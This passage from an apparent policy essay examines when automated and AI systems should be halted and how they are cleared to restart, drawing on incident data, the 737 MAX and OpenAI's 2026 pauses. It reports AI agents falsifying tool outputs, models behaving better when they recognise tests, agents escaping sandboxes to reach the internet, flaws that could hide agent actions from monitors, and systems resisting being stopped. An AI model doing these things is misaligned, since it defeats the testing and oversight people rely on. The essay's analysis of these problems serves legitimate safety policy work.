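Suppose the probability that the alarm is real (p) is 0.01, the potential harm (H) is $1,000,000 and the cost of halting (C) is $5,000. If the halt would prevent all the harm, the expected saving is 0.01 × 1 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. This is twice the cost of halting, so the operator should halt, even though the alarm is 99% likely to be false. If the halt would prevent only half the harm, perhaps because half the payments have already gone out, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $5,000. This equals the cost of halting, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either choice.

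Under this rule, the lowest value of p that would justify a halt is C / (e × H), which is 0.5% for the fully effective halt and 1% for the half-effective one.

But the rule compares halting only with doing nothing, so a halt can pass the test and still be the wrong choice. Suppose that the harm would build up evenly over 100 minutes, that a ten-minute check would show for certain whether the alarm is real, and that restricting the system would cost $500 and prevent 80% of the harm for as long as the restriction lasts. With a fully effective halt, the options compare like this:

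| Response | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Halt now | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Restrict and do nothing else | $8,000 | $500 | $7,500 |
| Check for ten minutes, then halt if the alarm is real | $9,000 | $50 | $8,950 |
| Restrict, check, then halt if the alarm is real | $9,800 | $550 | $9,250 |

Restricting the system while somebody checks is the best option here because it avoids an unnecessary halt in the 99% of cases where nothing is wrong. This choice depends on how quickly the harm would happen. If it would all happen in the first minute, a ten-minute check would finish too late, and the operator would have to restrict or halt the system at once.

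Better alarms can help even more. In the earlier example, an operator received 1,009 alarms a day, of which 9 were true. Halting for every alarm would cost about $5 million a day and prevent $9 million of harm. With the second check, the operator would halt 18 times a day, at a cost of $90,000, and prevent $8 million of harm.

The calculation also depends on whose losses the operator counts. If the courier company expects to pay only $400,000 of a $1,000,000 injury, a 1% risk of that injury has an expected cost to the company of $4,000, which is less than the $5,000 cost of a halt. The company would leave the robot running, even though a halt is worthwhile when the pedestrian's losses are included. An authority may be too ready to order a halt, because it doesn't lose the revenue. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under a government directive, its customers bore some of the losses.

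### Where the rule fails

An operator that has investigated thousands of alarms can use its records to estimate p, the probability that an alarm is real, but one whose new system has raised three false alarms cannot tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. The lowest value of p that would justify a halt is still useful, because staff only have to judge whether the true probability is above or below it. If their estimates run from 0.1% to 5% and the threshold falls within that range, they cannot use it to decide, and a good option is a restriction that causes little disruption, is easy to reverse and gives them time.

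Experience can also mislead people about p. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. Operators blamed a common condensation problem, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical that killed four workers. An AI agent could make the estimate of p worse by falsifying the evidence, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their tool outputs.

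*The harm cannot be undone.* A rule based on expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1,000,000 should not treat them as equal, and many people would object to pricing a death this way. For harms like these, a company can set a limit in advance, such as halting the system whenever the chance of a death exceeds one in a million, whatever the halt costs.

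A halt can also have lasting effects. After the US government stopped deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez describes a hypothetical AI system that diverts electricity from the plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the AI would not restart those plants, which would take days to recover. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The law should include a requirement like this, but developers should not use it as an excuse to build a system that cannot be stopped without serious harm.

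When there is no time for a person to decide, as with automatic braking, the company can still use the rule, but it has to calculate the threshold beforehand and build it into the machine.

An automatic response may be necessary even when a person has time to act. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots have both the means and the instruction to abandon the landing, so giving a dispatcher a stop button and a written rule may not be enough.

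Setting a default for when nobody answers, like the speed cap suggested earlier for unanswered alarms, is an old idea. Under the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, a driver who ran over a detonator, a small explosive clipped to the track as a warning, had to stop and then go on cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

### When many driverless cars stop at once

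Stopping to wait for help can be a poor default if many machines do it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its decision before it proceeds. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road. It said it would adapt them to the current size of its fleet and give the cars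 information about power cuts.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten staff can each answer two requests a minute. On a normal day cars send five requests a minute, and hardly any of them have to wait. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 20 minutes.

When a single car stopped to ask a person, it caused little disruption. The disruption rose sharply when many cars asked at the same time, since a blocked junction can delay an ambulance. An operator therefore can't assume that C for one machine holds for a whole fleet. It should test what happens when every machine asks for help at once, and give each one a safe action to take if no answer comes. For a taxi, that might mean crossing slowly when the junction is clear, or pulling into a side street.

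### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez tried to answer this question with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026, used 80 to develop his method, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

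In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In the other 241, the stops came from these sources:

| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation | 76 | Microsoft took Tay offline |
| A government agency | 58 | California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021 |
| A court | 41 | A Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
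| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | The provider cut the system off |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | The system stopped in real time |

Automatic cutoffs therefore accounted for only 13% of the stops and appeared in fewer than 3% of all the incidents.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nothing did. He found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all of them. In 340, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In another 506, the legal or institutional authority to stop it was missing, and in the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

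COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of a system that nobody had the authority to stop. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, and switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky. No authority could have ordered a stop in time, and the car lacked the technology to recognise the danger itself.

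The balance reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but something was missing | Missing authority | Missing technology | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |
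| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The rows overlap, because an incident can involve both an agentic system and physical harm. They suggest different priorities for different operators. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants probably needs to name someone who can suspend it, while the courier company also needs to build a working brake.

The finding about agentic systems comes mostly from vehicles and robots. Of the 30 incidents with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. Six cases are too few to show that the same problem dominates for language-model agents that send emails or write code.

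More autonomous systems were also more likely to be stopped. The share stopped was 18% for systems that were not agentic, 23% for those that assisted a human decision, and 32% for agentic ones. Perez does not claim to know why, but part of the reason may be that driverless cars need permits, which regulators can suspend. He found only two cases in the data of a system resisting being stopped: a Cruise taxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

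### How far can the incident data be trusted?

The database contains only reported incidents, and probably nobody reports it when an engineer quietly stops a system before it harms anyone. The true share of dangerous systems that people stop may therefore be well above 20%. Recent and highly visible harms are also more likely to appear in the database, and half the incidents date from 2024 or later.

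The definition of a stop is hard to apply. The study does not count a withdrawal made after the harm is complete. It therefore records no stop for a security robot that hit a child in a shopping centre in 2016, although the centre withdrew its robots within days. Yet it counts Uber's suspension of its driverless tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Perez reports that deciding the disputed cases the other way would raise the share of cases without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

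The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.32 for feasibility, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that two coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 41% of the time. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the full set, and decided the cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. When he checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed 5.

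No such agreement figure exists for the split between missing authority and missing technology. That split also depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other harmful content on online platforms. He counted these cases as missing authority because the law gave nobody a duty to remove the content across borders. He accepts that reliably screening it is not technically feasible either, so another researcher could reasonably count many of these cases as missing technology. Moving 191 of the 506 cases would reverse the overall result.

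The finding that people seldom stop harmful AI systems is much better supported, at least for incidents that reach the database. But the study does not measure whether stopping the systems would have done more good than harm. Some of the 340 operators who did not use an available stop may have judged correctly that halting the system would do more harm than leaving it running. Others may have ignored a warning, as Knight's staff did.

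## What must be shown before the system may act again?

Steiner and Unbehaun propose a start-up check that could run over a data connection to an independent authority. They consider it a workable way to prevent dangerous actions, for example in AI-controlled cars. A system that has departed from its trained behaviour needs a different kind of check before it returns to service, because the routine check did not prevent the departure.

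### What a start-up check can establish

Suppose the courier's robot runs its check at 6 am. It first calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from its program files, and compares it with the hash the manufacturer recorded when approving that version. If one character of the program has changed, the hashes will almost certainly differ. The robot then compares its settings with the approved ones, tests its brakes and sensors, and replays 50 recorded street scenes to see whether the software still responds as it did at approval.

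A check like this might have saved Knight Capital, because comparing the software on its eight servers before the market opened would have shown that one still had the old code.

But a start-up check can't find a fault in the approved version. If Waymo's cars had compared their software with the approved release every morning, they would have passed the check and still driven past stopped school buses. Testing the robot on 50 familiar scenes also doesn't show how it will act in an unfamiliar one, such as a pavement blocked by a fallen tree.

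The check is also weaker for a company that rents a language model over the internet, since it has no files to hash. It can only send test prompts and compare the answers statistically, as Chauvin and colleagues did.

The company must also decide what counts as a start. Some software runs for months without restarting, while an AI agent may begin 10,000 sessions a day. If each session began with 50 tests, the company would run 500,000 tests daily. It could instead compare hashes at every session and run the tests once a day and after each update.

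Requiring robots to connect to an outside authority also means that none could leave the depot if the authority's server failed at 6 am. The authority could avoid this by issuing two-day permits that robots renew every morning.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's return to service is a detailed example of a regulator deciding when automated control software could be used again. The software, called MCAS, was conventional code rather than AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

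The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, before investigators had established the cause. Two weeks later Boeing presented a software correction, but the FAA did not let the aircraft fly passengers again until 18 November 2020, 616 days after the grounding.

Much of that time went on problems that had not caused either crash. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight computer could push the nose down, and that some crews might take too long to recover. Boeing redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers checked each other. A later review found that some wires controlling the tail ran too close together. If the FAA had asked only whether Boeing had corrected the original fault, it might have missed both problems.

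The FAA proposed its conditions in August 2020 and gave the public 45 days to comment. The final order required airlines to do the following to each aircraft:

- install new flight-control software, which compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and cannot overpower the pilot
- install new display software, which warns pilots when the sensors disagree
- separate the wires
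- add new emergency procedures to the flight manual
- test the sensors
- make a test flight without passengers.

Pilots also needed new training, including time in a simulator.

Boeing designed the corrections, but the FAA set the conditions and had its pilots test the new software in flight. A board that included experts from NASA and the US Air Force reviewed the work, and regulators from Canada, Europe and Brazil helped to evaluate the pilots' procedures. Foreign regulators then made their own decisions. The EU's aviation regulator approved the aircraft in January 2021 and also allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that had distracted the crews. Chinese airlines did not resume flying passengers on it until January 2023.

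The FAA also took back work it had left to Boeing. During the original approval, Boeing's employees had done much of the assessment on the FAA's behalf, and key FAA staff did not know that Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail at each activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. After the grounding, the FAA's own inspectors examined each newly built aircraft before it could enter service.

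A system can return to service much sooner when inspectors can see the fault. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and approved an inspection procedure 18 days later. Airlines began flying the aircraft again within days of that approval. Engineers cannot inspect a neural network for the source of faulty behaviour the way they can check an aircraft for missing bolts.

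The comparison with AI systems fails mainly because retraining is harder to check than the MCAS fix. Engineers could describe the new MCAS in a few rules and work out what it would do with any pair of sensor readings. A developer that retrains a language model to stop it from breaking into servers can't read the change in the same way, and the retraining may alter other behaviour unintentionally. The FAA could also rely on trained pilots to step in, whereas an AI agent may act hundreds of times before anyone looks.

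Another difference is that the MAX was still a current aircraft after 20 months on the ground, whereas an AI model might be obsolete by then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the company's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability to February 2026. By September, OpenAI had placed another model, Astra, at the next level, "Critical". A regulator that took 20 months to approve each return to service would in effect be banning the model.

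### How many clean runs are enough?

Since nobody can yet read a trained model's rules, its developer has to rely heavily on testing. The arithmetic is simple. If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would give that result less than 5% of the time.

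| Failure rate to exclude | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

How long 30,000 runs take depends on the task. If the courier has 200 robots and each takes 150 corners a day, the fleet can complete 30,000 runs in one day. If an agent needs an hour for each task, 100 copies running at once would take 12.5 days.

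Even this may not be enough. The operator in the earlier example had 10 dangerous runs in every 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. If its corrected system passes 30,000 tests, the operator can be reasonably confident only that there will be fewer than 10 dangerous runs a day. It needs 300,000 clean runs to be equally confident that there will be fewer than one a day.

For the rarest harms, testing alone would take too long to show that a system is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

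A company can also fool itself by testing one repair after another. A system that fails in 1% of runs still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If the company tries ten repairs and none lowers that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The record of the system's return to service should therefore include the failed repairs as well as the one that passed.

Repeating the same tests can also mislead. If an agent attempts 100 tasks 300 times each, the 30,000 runs are not independent. If it fails only on certain kinds of task, the company has a sample of only 100, and the bound on the agent's failure rate is 3%.

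The tests must also resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. A robot that misjudges 1 in 100 wet corners but no dry ones could pass 30,000 tests in dry weather. In an autumn when half the corners are wet, it would fail at 1 in 200 corners, which is 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the tests seemed to establish.

### When the system recognises the test

A robot brakes more carefully in front of an inspector only if somebody has programmed it to. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

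Language models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work.

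A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model, but the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the reasoning to remove such thoughts, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement probably came from recognising the tests.

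If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 10% are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. So 30,000 clean runs count as 3,000, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the bound is 1 in 100, and if it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built simulated tasks that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. That difference is too large to be luck. But even 100 tests without an attempt would rule out only a rate above 3%, and Astra may have been better than its predecessor at recognising that it was being tested.

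A developer can make tests harder for a model to recognise by hiding them among real tasks, or by replaying real tasks with one detail changed. In 2025, Anthropic also tried suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals of being in a test, and the model misbehaved more in some cases.

The courier company has an easier option. It can run the corrected software in *shadow mode*, where the software receives live data from the street and decides how to steer, but the old, speed-capped version keeps control of the wheels. This tests the new software in realistic conditions without the danger. It can't show how the software would handle situations that its own choices would lead to, because the robot never gets into them. The company could then return five robots to normal service, and the rest a week later.

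### Is a corrected system a new one?

A repair can change a system so much that its earlier approval no longer covers it. The EU's AI Act calls this a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines it as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again. If the deployer or another company makes the change, that company generally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

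The simplest course for the recruitment software that began to rank women lower after an update would be to restore the previous version, which the provider has already assessed. It is less clear whether retraining the software to remove the bias would require a new assessment. The provider did not plan this change, and it certainly affects compliance, though for the better. A cautious provider would assess the software again.

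For most of the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without needing an outside body's approval. This duty will have little practical effect before December 2027.

The European Commission uses a different test when one company modifies another's general-purpose model. Its 2025 guidelines suggest treating the modified model as new if the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Kaplan's small models behaved markedly differently after training on harmful medical advice, though that training probably took a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

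The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices get future changes authorised in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

For example, the maker of a heart monitor might plan to retrain its software every year on new recordings. The plan could allow an update only if the software raises the alarm within 10 seconds in 99% of test cases, with no more false alarms than before. The maker could immediately release any update that met both limits.

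The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after sale, provided the first assessment covered the changes. Both rules work well for expected changes, but a departure and its repair are usually unexpected. A manufacturer could still get approval in advance for returning to the previous version or capping the robot's speed, and keep the full review for any new behaviour.

### When to revise the profile instead

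Sometimes the system is fine and the profile is out of date, but Steiner and Unbehaun give the authority no way to reply that the new behaviour is acceptable.

The company should revise the profile only if the new behaviour meets a requirement that does not come from the profile. Suppose the courier's rule is that a robot must be able to stop within one metre, that it takes 0.2 seconds to react, and that it slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it needs to brake:

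| Cornering speed | While reacting | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km/h | 0.22 m | 0.41 m | 0.63 m |
| 5 km/h | 0.28 m | 0.64 m | 0.92 m |
| 6 km/h | 0.33 m | 0.93 m | 1.26 m |

The robot fails at 6 km/h, so the company must change the robot. At 5 km/h it passes, and the company could reasonably change the profile instead, but not merely because the alarms have become annoying. The dispatcher who answers the alarms should therefore not be the one to approve that change, although she may be the first to suspect that the profile is wrong.

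The company should also keep the original profile, because small approved revisions, like gradual wear, can add up to a large change that no one notices.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped and restarted work on its most capable models, and its decisions show how restarting works when a company sets its own conditions.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release, the stage of training that rewards a model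 for good results.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. A few smaller experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

About three weeks after that restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes how an agent in a training run got past the company's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

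OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI did not say which safeguards it meant, or how anyone else could tell whether it had them.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It did not announce this until 23 October, about three weeks later.

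| | First pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and some use of code and tools | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Stated condition | Stronger security and more evidence of alignment | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Who judged it met | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days |
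| When the public learned of the restart | 1 September, four days after the largest run resumed | 23 October, 22 days after training resumed |

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and barred internet access before training resumed.

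Cutting off the models' internet access was probably the most useful of these measures, because it limits what a model can do even if nobody has corrected its behaviour. Like MCAS, the models returned to service with less power than before.

In its summary of the exercise, OpenAI said it did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit may still exist, as may easy ones that a monitor would notice. The result is also evidence about how well the models were contained, and doesn't show that they had become less inclined to look for a way out.

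### Should a company clear itself?

OpenAI wrote the conditions for both returns, collected the evidence and decided it was good enough. Others heard about its decisions, but OpenAI did not need their agreement. For example, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" when it slowed work on Astra in August.

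There is a good case for letting a company clear its own system to act again. The company knows the system best, can test it within days, and has its own reasons to avoid another embarrassment. OpenAI held back its largest training run, at what it calls great cost, without a regulator forcing it to. An outside body would need time to learn how the system works, and few have the staff to do so.

But every day of a halt costs the company money, and the pressure to resume is likely to be strongest when the evidence is doubtful. The restart in August is a reason for caution. OpenAI judged that its new requirements justified resuming the large run, and within a month an agent had found a configuration error. The reports do not establish that this agent was part of the restarted run, and an outside reviewer might have missed the error too. Still, nobody outside the company could look for it before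 the restart.

A small outside review has already found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system that the company had missed. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for the review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information.

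The reviewers could not have delayed a restart either. The FAA, by contrast, could keep the 737 MAX grounded until Boeing satisfied the agency, however confident Boeing was in its March 2019 correction. The FAA also published its conditions before they became final, so pilots and crash victims' families could object.

Requiring an outside body's agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision. The FAA had approved the original MCAS, relying heavily on Boeing's staff. Anthropic needed the US government's agreement to bring back Fable 5, but the public never saw either side's evidence. Perez considers that return a rare example of a staged reopening that depended on evidence. He surveyed 40 laws, standards and policies and found that none fully specifies when a halted system may resume.

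The outside body doesn't have to repeat all the company's work. When the company halts the system, it could write down its conditions for restarting, before the pressure to restart builds. It would then repair and test the system, and give an independent evaluator the results, including the failed repairs. The evaluator would repeat the case that caused the halt, try to defeat the repair and check that the company had installed it. If these checks had taken two researchers three days in September, OpenAI's pause would have been about a quarter longer.

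Requiring an outside body's agreement would be excessive for a chatbot that mentions goblins too often, and the developer can reasonably clear such a system itself. Outside agreement makes more sense when the system has harmed or broken into something that belongs to other people, or could do so if the repair failed. The outside body also needs a deadline, since a halt can otherwise drag on just because nobody has read the file. If the courier's evaluator has not answered after ten days, the robots could go back to work at 3 km/h, but not at full speed.
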